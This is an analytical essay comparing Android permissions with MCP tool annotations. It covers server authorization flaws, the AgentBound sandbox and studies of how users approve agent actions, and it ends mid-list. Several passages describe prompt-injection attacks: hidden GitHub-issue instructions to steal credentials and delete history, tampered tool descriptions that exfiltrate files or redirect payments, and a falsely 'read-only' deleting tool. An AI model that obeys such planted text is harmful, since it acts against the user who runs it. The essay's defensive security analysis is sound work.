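An Android developer and an MCP server developer can both mislead people about what their software does. The Android developer might describe a flashlight app as harmless, leave `SEND_SMS` out of its manifest and still write code to text a premium number. The MCP server developer might offer a tool called `list_old_files`, set `readOnlyHint` to `true` and write code that deletes the files it lists.

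### A blocked text and a deleted file

The flashlight app has to send the text through Android's messaging service. The service checks whether the app holds `SEND_SMS` and rejects the request because it doesn't. The developer's description of the app doesn't affect this check.

The tool's annotation can make the deletion easier, because a host application that trusts the server may skip its confirmation dialog and send the call immediately. The server, an ordinary program on the user's computer, then requests the deletion from the operating system. The operating system checks only whether the user's account may delete the files, and it allows the deletion because the files belong to the user and the server runs under the same account.

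| | Text without `SEND_SMS` | Deletion by a "read-only" tool |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer declared | No request to send texts | That the tool changes nothing |
| What carries out the action | Android's messaging service | The MCP server, through the operating system |
| What the system checks | Whether the app holds `SEND_SMS` | Whether the user's account may delete the file |
| What happens | The app gets an error | The file is gone |

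The operating system can't check the deletion against the annotation, because the annotation exists only in messages between the server and the host application. The host application receives the annotation but can't observe the deletion.

Someone therefore has to add a check that doesn't depend on the annotation. If the user runs the server in a sandbox that makes the folder read-only, the deletion fails. For a database, an administrator can give the server a read-only account. MCP has no mechanism that sets up these limits from an annotation such as `readOnlyHint: true`.

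### What use is a hint that may be false?

MCP's designers knew about this problem from the start. The Model Context Protocol post *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, March 2026) recounts the discussion of the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought annotations would be very useful if a client could trust them, but he wondered how a client would use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title.

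Hosmer's stricter view, which includes the title, seems right wherever a person relies on the title to make a decision. Hungerford and her coauthors consider the title useful even from an untrusted server, since they think the worst result is a bad display name. But if the host application shows the title in an approval prompt, a tool that deletes files could appear there as "Tidy up folder", and the user might approve it for that reason.

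As a compromise, the designers called every annotation a hint and required clients to distrust hints by default, but let each client decide how far to rely on a server it knows something about. This only partly answers Spahr-Summers. A client still can't safely use the `readOnlyHint` of a server it knows nothing about, and anything it does know about a server has to come from outside the protocol.

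The March 2026 post also distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. If a proposed annotation is useful only if it is true, the maintainers want its proposer to look for a solution in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime instead.

By that test, `readOnlyHint` is an awkward case. It is most often used to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation, and skipping confirmation is safe only if the hint is true or something else limits the damage. Skipping it also fits poorly with the previous revision of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), which states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The two are compatible only if a user can consent in advance to a whole class of tools, and that consent then depends on the accuracy of the annotation that puts a tool in that class.

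Developers have nevertheless proposed more annotations. One proposal, written by people from GitHub and OpenAI, covers trust and sensitive data, and others would add a `secretHint` and an `unsafeOutputHint`. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected that he couldn't tell how an early draft of another proposal would change a client's behavior.

An interest group now discusses the proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, lets the group make recommendations but not binding changes. One of its open questions is whether a tool's results should also carry annotations. That could help with an email search, where some results may come from colleagues and others from strangers.

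### Hints from known publishers

Hints make more sense when the host application's owner knows who wrote them. A company that runs its own MCP servers has little reason to mislabel its tools, and it can correct any wrong annotations it finds. It can also feed the annotations into a policy engine, a program that applies rules to each call. The maintainers' examples are "no destructive tools without approval" and a ban on open-world tools in sessions that have accessed private data.

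A policy engine can tolerate some wrong hints if it has other information. For example, it could approve a "read-only" call only if the server's credentials are also read-only. A false hint then wouldn't let the tool change anything, and a missing hint would cause one unnecessary prompt for the user.

A known publisher can still make mistakes. Many app developers got their privacy labels wrong because they didn't know what the third-party code in their apps was doing. MCP servers also include third-party code, so trusting a publisher's honesty is a weaker reason to skip a confirmation than it seems.

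Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* proposes that a registry, or curated list of servers, check annotations against the source code. Companies could then treat the annotations as verified. The check would catch many honest mistakes and some lies. However, like app store review, it works only for the version examined, and only if the operator runs that version.

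Few users can see or use the annotations. In March 2026, MCP's maintainers knew of no client that let people filter tools by annotation. The closest feature in use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had switched on.

### Servers on other people's machines

Android can restrict a flashlight app because the app runs on the user's phone. A remote MCP server runs on its operator's machines, so no sandbox on the user's side can contain it. If a note-taking company offers a "read-only" search tool that deletes old notes from the company's own database, neither the user's computer nor the host application can prevent the deletion.

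The user can sometimes limit a remote server through a third party. Someone who connects a calendar assistant to their mail account can give it an access token that allows reading mail but not deleting it. The mail provider then enforces that limit regardless of the assistant's annotations. The limit doesn't cover data that the server's operator already holds.

The analogy with phones partly holds here, because Android can't control what happens to contacts after an app uploads them. The difference is one of degree, since many sensitive actions on a phone happen on the device, while a remote MCP server does all of its work elsewhere.

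### No common place to put the check

Android's permission checks are hard to copy for MCP tools, even on the user's own computer. Android's designers could put a check in front of each sensitive function because apps had to use those functions. MCP tools do far more varied things, such as issuing refunds, merging code or posting messages, and no common programming interface covers them all.

A local server has to go through the operating system to open a file or a network connection, so a sandbox can control those operations. But the sandbox can't easily distinguish harmless uses from harmful ones. For example, saving a draft email and sending it may both look like encrypted requests to the same mail provider, so a sandbox that allows one would also allow the other.

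This leaves much of the work to server developers, whom the specification requires to implement access controls. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) investigates how well they do this by looking for "caller identity confusion", in which a server lets one caller use an authorization that somebody else obtained. For example, some servers log in to Slack once, with a powerful token. Any program that can reach such a server can then read and post messages under that account without having the token.

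The researchers collected 6,137 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript and built a program, MCPAuthChecker, to analyze them. It first finds where in the code a tool call begins to take effect, which is difficult because developers register tools in many ways. It then follows each path from there to a sensitive operation, such as running a command, and looks for an authorization check along the path. If there is a check but the code doesn't show whether it applies to every call, MCPAuthChecker runs the server and tests whether a call succeeds.

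MCPAuthChecker flagged 2,846 servers as insecure, or 46.4% of the total. The researchers' breakdown, though, contains only 2,554 secure servers, which makes 5,400 altogether. Among those, the insecure share is closer to 53%. A server could have more than one of these problems:

| Problem | Servers | Share of the 5,400 |
|---|---|---|
| No authorization check | 1,279 | 24% |
| One check, with the result stored and reused | 242 | 4% |
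| Checks at runtime that are incomplete or rely on state in memory | 1,639 | 30% |

The paper's abstract states that most servers rely on persistent authorization, but the breakdown doesn't support this. The last two rows would add up to only 35%, even if they didn't overlap.

The tool seems fairly reliable. In tests on a sample of 100 projects, it detected 92% of authorization checks in Python and 90% in the other two languages, with false-positive rates under 5%. It is less clear how many of the flagged servers an attacker could exploit. The researchers assumed an attacker who can send calls to a server that a legitimate user has already authorized. But many local servers communicate only with the host application that started them, and a missing check matters much less there. The 46.4% is therefore best read as the share of servers whose code would be unsafe if strangers could reach it.

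A smaller check by Huang and colleagues gives a better idea of the immediate danger. Of 87 widely used MCP-related projects, each with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, eight (9%) had authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. This figure covers only one very serious kind of harm. In the larger dataset, 23 of the 66 servers with more than 1,000 stars (35%) were secure, compared with 48% of those with 50 stars or fewer. With so few popular servers, this is only weak evidence that they are less secure.

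Huang and colleagues compare MCP with Android. Android enforces permissions the same way however an app is written, while each MCP server's developer has to write the authorization logic. Android also identifies the calling app to the service that checks its permissions. An MCP server often can't tell which of several agents or programs is calling, because the model in between may not pass on the user's identity.

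Their main suggested fix was to create a separate session for each connection, tied to the caller's identity, during the opening exchange between client and server. Servers can no longer rely on the protocol for this. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed protocol-level sessions, according to the MCP changelog, and also removed the opening exchange, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's account of the release.

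A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping cart, now gives the client a handle like `bsk_a1b2c3` to send with later calls. The Model Context Protocol documentation advises servers with logins to treat the handle only as a name and to check on every call whether the caller may use it. That is the right kind of check, but the documentation only recommends it, so developers who forgot to check callers before can forget again. The study's figures predate this revision, so they don't show whether it has helped.

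### Tools that are dangerous together

An Android permission or a tool annotation describes one capability at a time, but some risks come from combinations. The developer Simon Willison calls the best-known combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an attacker who can plant instructions in the untrusted content may get the agent to find the private data and send it out.

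The maintainers mention a demonstration that combined an MCP calendar server, a tool that runs code on the user's computer, and a Google Calendar event with a malicious description. The calendar tool could have had accurate annotations and worked as its developer intended. The danger came from using it in the same session as the other tool, and neither tool's annotations could have revealed that.

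Enck and colleagues addressed a simpler version of this problem on early Android phones. Their tool, Kirin, checked the permissions in an app's manifest against rules about dangerous combinations before installing the app. For example, an app that can tell when a call is in progress, record sound and use the internet could eavesdrop on phone calls, although each permission has ordinary uses.

A host application could apply similar rules to agents, but it would have to apply them to the whole session. Kirin examined one app from one developer, whereas agent users routinely combine tools from several servers, whose developers may know nothing about each other. However, a host application can act while the agent is working, so it needn't forbid a combination outright. It could let the agent use a message-sending tool freely until the agent reads a web page, and require approval afterwards.

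The bigger difficulty is that MCP hints aren't enforced, whereas Kirin could rely on an enforced manifest. If a developer had left out the permission to record sound, the app would have passed Kirin's rule but couldn't have recorded anything. An MCP tool would work the same even if its developer left out a warning about private data. Rules about combinations therefore work much better with enforced declarations than with hints, and the existing hints don't cover private data.

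Some useful tools would also break almost any such rule by themselves. An email account contains private data, strangers can write to it, and its owner can send messages from it. Blocking that combination would rule out most email assistants, and asking for approval each time would add more prompts.

### Borrowed permissions

An app can also bypass the permission check on text messages by going through another app. Suppose the phone has a messaging app that holds `SEND_SMS` and sends a text whenever any other app requests one. The flashlight app can't use the messaging service directly, but it can send a request to the messaging app. The service then checks the messaging app's permission, finds it and sends the text.

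Felt and colleagues studied this problem separately from overprivilege and called it permission re-delegation. Security researchers call a program like the messaging app a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Felt and colleagues proposed that Android reduce the messaging app's permissions while it handles such a request, so that it can't do anything the requesting app couldn't.

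Servers with caller identity confusion are confused deputies in the same way, because they use their stored authorization for anyone who calls. An agent can also be a confused deputy, and that is harder to fix. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who lets an agent work on a project and asks it to summarize recent GitHub issues. One issue contains hidden instructions to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent runs with the developer's own privileges, so the operating system allows every step, and the logs show only normal-looking tool calls.

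Android can identify the app that made a request and reduce the permissions accordingly. An agent's request may result from a mixture of the user's instructions, tool descriptions, web pages and earlier results, and no one can reliably tell which of them caused a particular call. A cautious host application could instead treat the whole session as tainted once the agent has read anything untrusted, which is workable but will also restrict many harmless calls.

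Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering. They found that researchers know much more about attacks than about running agents safely, and judged the literature weak on controls for deployed agents and ways to revoke capabilities. Only ten of the papers had appeared in peer-reviewed venues, which is unsurprising given that 31 of them came out in 2025.

### Tool annotations in the browser

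WebMCP is a proposed way for websites to offer tools to agents in the user's browser. A shop could register a checkout tool so an agent wouldn't have to work out which buttons to press. WebMCP is a draft and not an official web standard (Web Machine Learning Community Group, *WebMCP*). Google has been testing it, starting with Chrome 149, with websites that sign up for a trial (Chrome for Developers, 2026).

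The tool's code runs in the web page, so Chrome's ordinary restrictions on websites apply to it. A shop's tool can't delete files from the user's disk, however it is annotated. But the agent may be working while the user is logged in, and a tool marked read-only could still place an order on the shop's server.

Google's security guidance for websites, also from Chrome for Developers (2026), covers both hints and limits that the browser enforces:

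| Declaration | What it is for | If the developer gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Helps the agent decide when to ask the user | The tool can still change things |
| `consequentialHint` | Marks actions such as transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask first | If it is missing, the agent may not ask |
| `untrustedContentHint` | Marks output that may contain other people's text | If it is missing, the agent may be less careful |
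| `exposedTo` | Lists other websites that may use the tool | Listed websites get access, and Chrome blocks the rest |

Unlike `readOnlyHint`, the second and third hints make a tool look more dangerous when set. An agent can safely believe such a warning from any website, since the worst result is unnecessary caution. This only partly answers Spahr-Summers's question, because a dishonest website will leave the warning out, so an agent can't take a missing warning as evidence that the tool is safe.

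The `exposedTo` list is more like a host permission, because Chrome enforces it. It protects the website's tools and the user's data from other websites, but it doesn't protect an agent from the website that wrote the tool. A separate setting is more useful for that, because it prevents embedded content from another website from registering tools unless the page's developer explicitly allows it.

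Google's advice to agent developers is less strict than MCP's trust rule. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends assuming that a tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly indicates otherwise. It doesn't limit this exception to trusted websites, even though the same page warns that websites may hide malicious instructions in tool definitions. An agent that followed this recommendation literally would skip confirmation for any tool clearly described as read-only, even if the website was untrusted. The page also recommends other precautions, such as restricting the agent to websites relevant to the task and having a second model check each planned call against the user's request.

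The design of agent-browser, a command-line tool, is consistent with Hosmer's position. Its documentation classes all names, descriptions and annotations supplied by a page as untrusted data, and warns against accepting a page's claim that the user has consented. The tool labels this material as untrusted before an agent reads it, but the documentation cautions that the labels don't protect against planted instructions.

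WebMCP's designers haven't finished working out these risks. Reviews of its architecture, privacy and security were still under way when the group met in August 2026. In the minutes, W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), Dominic Farolino explains that the group was trying to clarify how WebMCP's threats differ from MCP's. A draft analysis of those threats already existed.

Some of the problems come from ambiguity rather than false statements. In the November 2025 slides *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, Victor Huang of Microsoft gives the example of a shopping tool called `finalizeCart`. A user who only wants to see the final contents of the cart may end up buying them, because the agent can't tell from the name whether the tool shows the cart or completes the purchase. A correct `readOnlyHint` would resolve the ambiguity, which is a good argument for hints from honest websites.

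Huang's other example is a kind of overprivilege. A tool that searches for dresses might reasonably ask for a size and a price, but a website could add fields for the user's age, location and whether they are pregnant. An agent that knows these things may fill them in without asking. The tool changes nothing, so its developer could truthfully mark it read-only. The agent can prevent this harm much more easily than it can prevent a file from being deleted, because it controls what it sends. It can leave the extra fields blank, or refuse to make the call if the website requires them.

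## AgentBound, a permission manifest enforced around MCP servers

The `list_old_files` tool could delete files because nothing enforced its read-only annotation. Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound, which enforces access limits on MCP servers running on the user's computer. The developer lists the kinds of access a server needs in a manifest, and the user narrows them to particular folders and addresses. The server then runs in a container, a type of sandbox with its own files and network connections, that blocks all other access. Developers don't have to change the server's code.

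### A vocabulary from Android and macOS

The researchers started with 11 papers on what people use AI agents for and found 16 uses, such as tutoring and drafting legal documents. They broke each use down into technical actions and matched every action to the closest Android permission. An agent that looks things up online, for example, needs `INTERNET`.

Most MCP servers run on desktop computers, so the researchers then compared this list with Transparency, Consent, and Control, the macOS system that controls apps' access to things like the camera. They removed permissions that only make sense on a phone, such as the one for body sensors, and merged precise and approximate location into one capability. They also added access to the clipboard, to other running programs and to environment variables, which are settings that often contain passwords or API keys. The result was 18 capabilities:

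| Category | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Files | Read, write, delete |
| System | Read environment variables, set them, run commands, manage running programs |
| Network | Connect to other computers, accept connections, use Bluetooth |
| Devices | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
| Other | Location, notifications, read the clipboard, write to the clipboard |

This list is much easier to learn than Android's, but its permissions are less specific about the data involved. The researchers' initial list included Android's permission to read the calendar, but the final list has no equivalent. A server for an online calendar would therefore declare network access, just like a weather server.

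### Two servers and a planted instruction

In the researchers' main example, an agent writes documentation for a software project. It uses one MCP server to read and write files and another to fetch web pages. The first server's manifest might look like this:

```json
{
  "description": "Reads and writes local files",
  "permissions": [
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.write"
  ]
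}
```

The second server's manifest lists only `mcp.ac.network.client`. Neither manifest grants anything yet. When the agent first runs, the user lets the file server read the project's folder and write to its README file, and lets the web server connect to one documentation website. If the agent requests a kind of access that isn't in the manifest, such as access to environment variables, AgentBound stops the run.

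Suppose an attacker changes a tool description to tell the model to empty every file it reads and send the contents to malicious.org. The model may obey, but the file server can't write to the source code and the web server can't reach malicious.org. The agent could still empty the README, because it needs to write to that file to do its job.

### How the container enforces the grant

AgentBound runs each server in its own Docker container, which has no access by default. It then grants only the access that the manifest and the user allow.

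AgentBound controls file access with mounts, which make a folder on the computer available inside the container as either read-only or read-write. The server can't open a folder that isn't mounted. Because there are only two modes, a server that can write to a folder can also delete the files in it, even though the permission vocabulary treats writing and deleting as separate capabilities.

AgentBound passes only approved environment variables into the container. For example, a weather server can get the key for its weather service without getting the user's cloud password.

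Network access is harder to restrict. The container downloads and installs the server's package, then looks up the IP addresses of the approved websites, adds them to its firewall, and blocks all other traffic. This leaves two gaps that the researchers don't list among AgentBound's limitations. Some packages run their own code during installation, before the network restrictions are in place. Unrelated websites can also share an IP address if they use the same hosting service, so approving one site may let the server reach others.

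AgentBound implements limits only for files, environment variables and the network. On some systems, a container could be given access to a camera or microphone, but only full access or none. Finer control over these devices, and over location, the clipboard and notifications, would need a trusted companion app outside the container.

The container barely slows a server down. It added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac and 0.29 on Linux. Starting a server took about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds longer, not counting the time to download and install its package.

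### Manifests written by language models

Existing MCP servers don't come with these manifests, so the researchers had language models write them. They chose the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from PulseMCP, a directory of about 6,000, and could download 296. For each server, GPT-5 mini read the code and documentation and wrote five drafts, which GPT-5 combined into one. This cost about $99, including a second run that used Android's own permissions for comparison.

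According to these manifests, 83% of the servers needed to connect to the network, 80% needed environment variables and 74% needed to read files. These capabilities are so common that they do little to help a user decide which server to distrust. The same was true of access to all sites, which most popular Firefox extensions requested. The particular folders and addresses a server needs are more informative.

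The researchers then posted the manifests for 96 of the servers on GitHub and asked the developers to check them, but 74% of the requests got no reply. The reported percentages imply that developers accepted 17 manifests, rejected four and were still discussing another four. The researchers report that 80.9% were correct without changes, which matches 17 of the 21 manifests with a verdict. With so few verdicts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 92%, even if the developers who replied were typical.

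Most of the objections were about excessive permissions. One developer pointed out that his server called web services and didn't need to read files. Another wanted to limit access to the environment variables the server used, which AgentBound can do when the server runs. Some developers suggested separating required capabilities from optional ones, as Chrome's extension manifests do.

Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 of these servers, which took each of them eight hours. The models' manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 decisions (96%) about whether a server needed a capability. The total of 816 assumes 17 capabilities per server, although the published list has 18. Many decisions were easy, since few servers need a camera or Bluetooth. Only 28 of the 48 manifests (58%) matched completely.

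In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the model left out a capability that the researcher included. If the server needs the missing capability, some feature will fail and somebody will probably notice, but an unnecessary capability causes no error, just like an unnecessary permission on Android.

### Which attacks it stopped

The researchers first wrote a server that steals an SSH key, a file that lets its owner log in to other computers. Without AgentBound, the theft succeeded. When AgentBound blocked network access, the server could read the key but not send it. Blocking file access as well stopped the server from reading the key.

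They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound blocked the attacks on eight of them and failed to block five. The last server combined several attacks, and AgentBound could stop only some of those. These examples show where the line falls:

| Attack | Blocked? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A maps server secretly contacts a different address | Yes | The firewall allows only the maps service |
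| A weather tool's new description tells the agent to read a system file | Yes | The container has no access to the file |
| A time server's description tells the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments | No | Another server makes the payment through a connection it is allowed to use |
| An attacker slips commands into a server's database query | No | The server needs the database |

The time server needs hardly any access to do harm because the attack is text that the model reads, so a tighter manifest for that server wouldn't help. The host application would have to keep the description from influencing payments, or someone would have to check the recipient.

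The tests were also somewhat favorable to AgentBound. The researchers wrote the manifests for ten of the 14 servers during testing and used manifests generated from the harmless original versions for the other four. The person approving access also knew that this was a test. A real attacker could write the manifest and would request whatever permissions the attack needed.

### Weaknesses it shares with Android

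AgentBound can't stop a server from misusing access it legitimately has. For example, a server that connects to GitHub to list a project's open issues could also post a password in a public comment, or delete the project if the user's access token allows that.

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested permissions for individual tool calls and found that they couldn't detect sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to an approved destination. Zhang addresses this in Agent libOS by labeling data by sensitivity and checking whether the recipient may have it. However, Agent libOS doesn't contain local MCP servers as AgentBound does, because it runs them as ordinary programs under the user's account. The two approaches could complement each other.

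Developers can also declare more permissions than their server needs, as they did with Android apps. Users can still grant less than the manifest requests, which Android's installation list never allowed, but an impatient user might approve access to their whole home folder. A directory of servers could compare each manifest with the server's code, as Stowaway did for apps. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes something similar for skills, packages that extend what an agent can do. Its tool analyzes the code to verify the declared capabilities before installation, and a sandbox then enforces them.

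AgentBound brings back consent prompts. If a server always contacts the same address, its manifest can already include that address when the user imports it. But if a server needs different folders on each run, the user has to approve them every time. An agent that does research on the open web is an even worse fit, because nobody can list the websites in advance, so the user would have to approve them one by one or allow them all.

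### Competing systems

There is little sign that people have adopted AgentBound. *agent-bound* (dortort, 2026), an independent version, had no stars on GitHub. Its permission checker is only advisory. It determines whether an action should be allowed but doesn't intercept it.

Anthropic, which created MCP, has a format called MCP bundles for packaging local servers. According to Remote OpenClaw's *Build an MCPB (Bundled Local MCP Server)*, the bundle's manifest has no section for permissions, and the server runs with all of the user's privileges. The company datHere complained in January 2026 that its bundle therefore triggered a warning about access to "everything on your computer", although it was designed to open only folders the user had chosen. In a GitHub proposal titled *Feature Request*, datHere suggested letting developers declare a narrower scope and showing users a milder warning.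 The current warning is alarming but accurate, whereas the proposal didn't include enforcement, so a dishonest developer could get the milder warning and still read the whole disk.

ToolHive, an open-source program from Stacklok, is closer to AgentBound and already available. It runs each local server in a container and limits the server to the files, websites and ports in a permission profile. According to Stacklok's *Network isolation*, network limits have been on by default since version 0.30.1.

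| | AgentBound | ToolHive |
|---|---|---|
| Where the permissions come from | The developer's manifest, narrowed by the user | The user's own profile, or one from ToolHive's registry |
| How it limits the network | A firewall that checks IP addresses | A proxy that checks website names and ports |
| Network access without a manifest or profile | None | Any website |

ToolHive's proxy avoids the problem of shared IP addresses, but it handles only web traffic, so a server that connects directly to a database has to run without it. The last row shows a more serious weakness. An unknown server is the least likely to have a profile in the registry, and unless the user writes one, the server can send data to any website.

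Microsoft is testing a system in Windows that is more like Android's, in which the server's developer declares which user folders it needs to access and Windows asks the user to approve. The server runs under a separate account, so it can't open the user's files without permission. But the permission applies to the whole host application, so if the user lets a document server read their files, every other server in that application can read them too. The servers also have internet access, so any of them could upload the files.

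VS Code added a sandbox for local servers on macOS and Linux in March 2026, according to awesome-ai-radar's *VS Code 1.112 Ships MCP Server Sandboxing and Expanded Agent Autonomy*. The user writes the sandbox rules, and VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* says the editor then approves the server's tool calls automatically. Automatic approval makes sense for a server that only edits files in one folder. For the GitHub server, it would remove the confirmation before a project is deleted, and the sandbox would still allow the deletion.

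Other sandboxes for agents don't necessarily cover MCP servers. The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, restricts the shell commands that the agent runs, but Anthropic says that local MCP servers run outside it. Docker gives a similar warning in *MCP gateway* about local servers in its own sandbox product. Someone who turns on either sandbox may wrongly assume that it also restricts their MCP servers.

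### Remote servers

AgentBound and its competitors can't contain remote servers. Stacklok states that ToolHive's network settings don't apply to remote servers, and VS Code's sandbox is only for local ones.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a remote server whose operator adds a tool for deleting code repositories. Almost all host applications make new tools available to the agent automatically, so the agent could use this one without the user's knowledge. Even if the operator had published a manifest of files and network addresses, it wouldn't reveal the change.

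This limitation may matter more in the future. Anthropic advises developers who want a listing in its directory to build a remote server or include a local one in a plugin. Remote servers reach people on all of Anthropic's apps, whereas a bundle works only on the computer where someone installs it. If developers choose remote servers for their wider reach, fewer servers will run where a container like AgentBound's can restrict them.

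## Whether people can judge agents' requests for approval

AgentBound still leaves the user to decide which folders and addresses a server may use, and many host applications also ask for approval before individual tool calls. Few Android users read the permission list when they install an app, but users who were prompted while using an app gave mostly sensible reasons for their answers. An agent's prompt is harder to judge than either, because it concerns one action that a model has just chosen, often in the middle of work the user isn't following closely.

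Agents' requests for approval also come far more often than mobile apps' permission prompts. People in Cao and colleagues' Android study answered about 21 prompts each in 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), its coding agent, Claude Code, asks developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day through permission prompts.

### What approval rates show

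Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to the same post, up from 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* earlier in the year. Anthropic takes such rates as a sign that many people click without reading, but they don't prove it. Most prompts are probably for routine commands, and if one command in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. The rise could mean that people pay less attention or that the agent proposes fewer bad commands.

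When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. So they are willing to say no, at least to something they can easily understand. But people expect to revise plans, so a rejection may only mean that they want a change.

Approval rates also leave out actions that users were never asked to approve. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

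The Decoder reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* puts the rate for experienced users at roughly twice that, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch its general direction instead of checking each step. That may work well for a long coding task, but not for a deletion that finishes in a fraction of a second, before anyone can interrupt it.

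### Tests with a known right answer

A better test is to show people a request they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

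Habituation would explain that fall, but so would differences between people, since testers who click quickly get through more prompts. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so developers may do better in real work. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with auto mode, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the result is much stronger evidence of a problem than the 97% figure, because approving these commands was clearly wrong.

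Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, got a less bleak result with people who don't work in software. The participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and other errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount.

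One group of 34 people answered a prompt for every action. They approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the excessive ones, so they weren't approving everything by reflex. Another group of 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The table shows how often each group approved the excessive actions when asked.

| Action beyond the assigned tasks | Prompt for every action | Own rules |
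|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

Participants could have settled these decisions in advance with their rules, but they set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask". Counting the actions that their other rules allowed or blocked, 60% of the excessive actions went through, compared with 40% in the first group. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already dealt with the risk. The groups were small, and Yan recruited part of the second group later, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

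Some of these approvals may also have been deliberate. Nobody had asked the assistant to call the airport, but many people would be glad it did.

In Yan's experiment, the people who answered every prompt refused 60% of the excessive actions, while Anthropic's testers refused 14% of the dangerous commands. Differences between the tests probably explain much of this gap. Yan's participants read plain sentences, and more than a third of the actions warranted closer scrutiny. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command among routine ones, which is closer to real work with a coding agent. Both experiments scored people's decisions but not their explanations, so neither can distinguish people who misunderstood a request from people who didn't read it.

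### What developers report about themselves

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default, with some giving more than one answer. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

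In the survey, 73% of respondents also claimed to fully understand what agents do. Almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at more length, said they understood only partly or not at all.

Participants used reasonable criteria. About three-quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and two-thirds were less likely to approve something that didn't fit the task. Nearly everyone (98%) was more comfortable with read-only access, but 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Some read-only tools can access sensitive data, so a prompt that described one only as read-only might reassure people who would otherwise refuse.

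Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action. Depending on the type, 21% to 36% often approved actions without close review, and 64% did so for at least one type. They were least careful about access to the internet, outside services and connected tools, the category that best fits MCP.

Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used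 agents. This doesn't show that awareness caused the difference, but awareness clearly isn't enough to make people review actions closely.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands without looking closely. Having something concrete to check may help people judge better, or careful people may just be more likely to read diffs.

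### Asking less often

Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands run freely within set limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the sandbox notifies the user only when a command tries to reach a folder or server outside those limits. Anthropic reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84%. The figure comes from use inside the company, according to *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), a Japanese translation of the post that introduced the sandbox.

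With the sandbox, a developer who used to see 50 prompts would see eight. That reduction doesn't measure how well people judge the requests they still see, and Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. The protection comes mainly from the sandbox's limits, which don't apply to local MCP servers.

Another approach is to predict the user's answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) presented hypothetical situations to 205 people to learn what influences their permission decisions, so that software could make those decisions for them. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people may have approved out of fatigue. A system that learned from such approvals would repeat the users' mistakes.

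Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Claude Code returns to manual prompts if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### The 2012 decision procedure

In *How to Ask for Permission*, Felt and colleagues treated attention as a limited resource that platforms should save for severe risks. They proposed choosing how to grant each permission separately, by going through five questions in order until one gives an answer:

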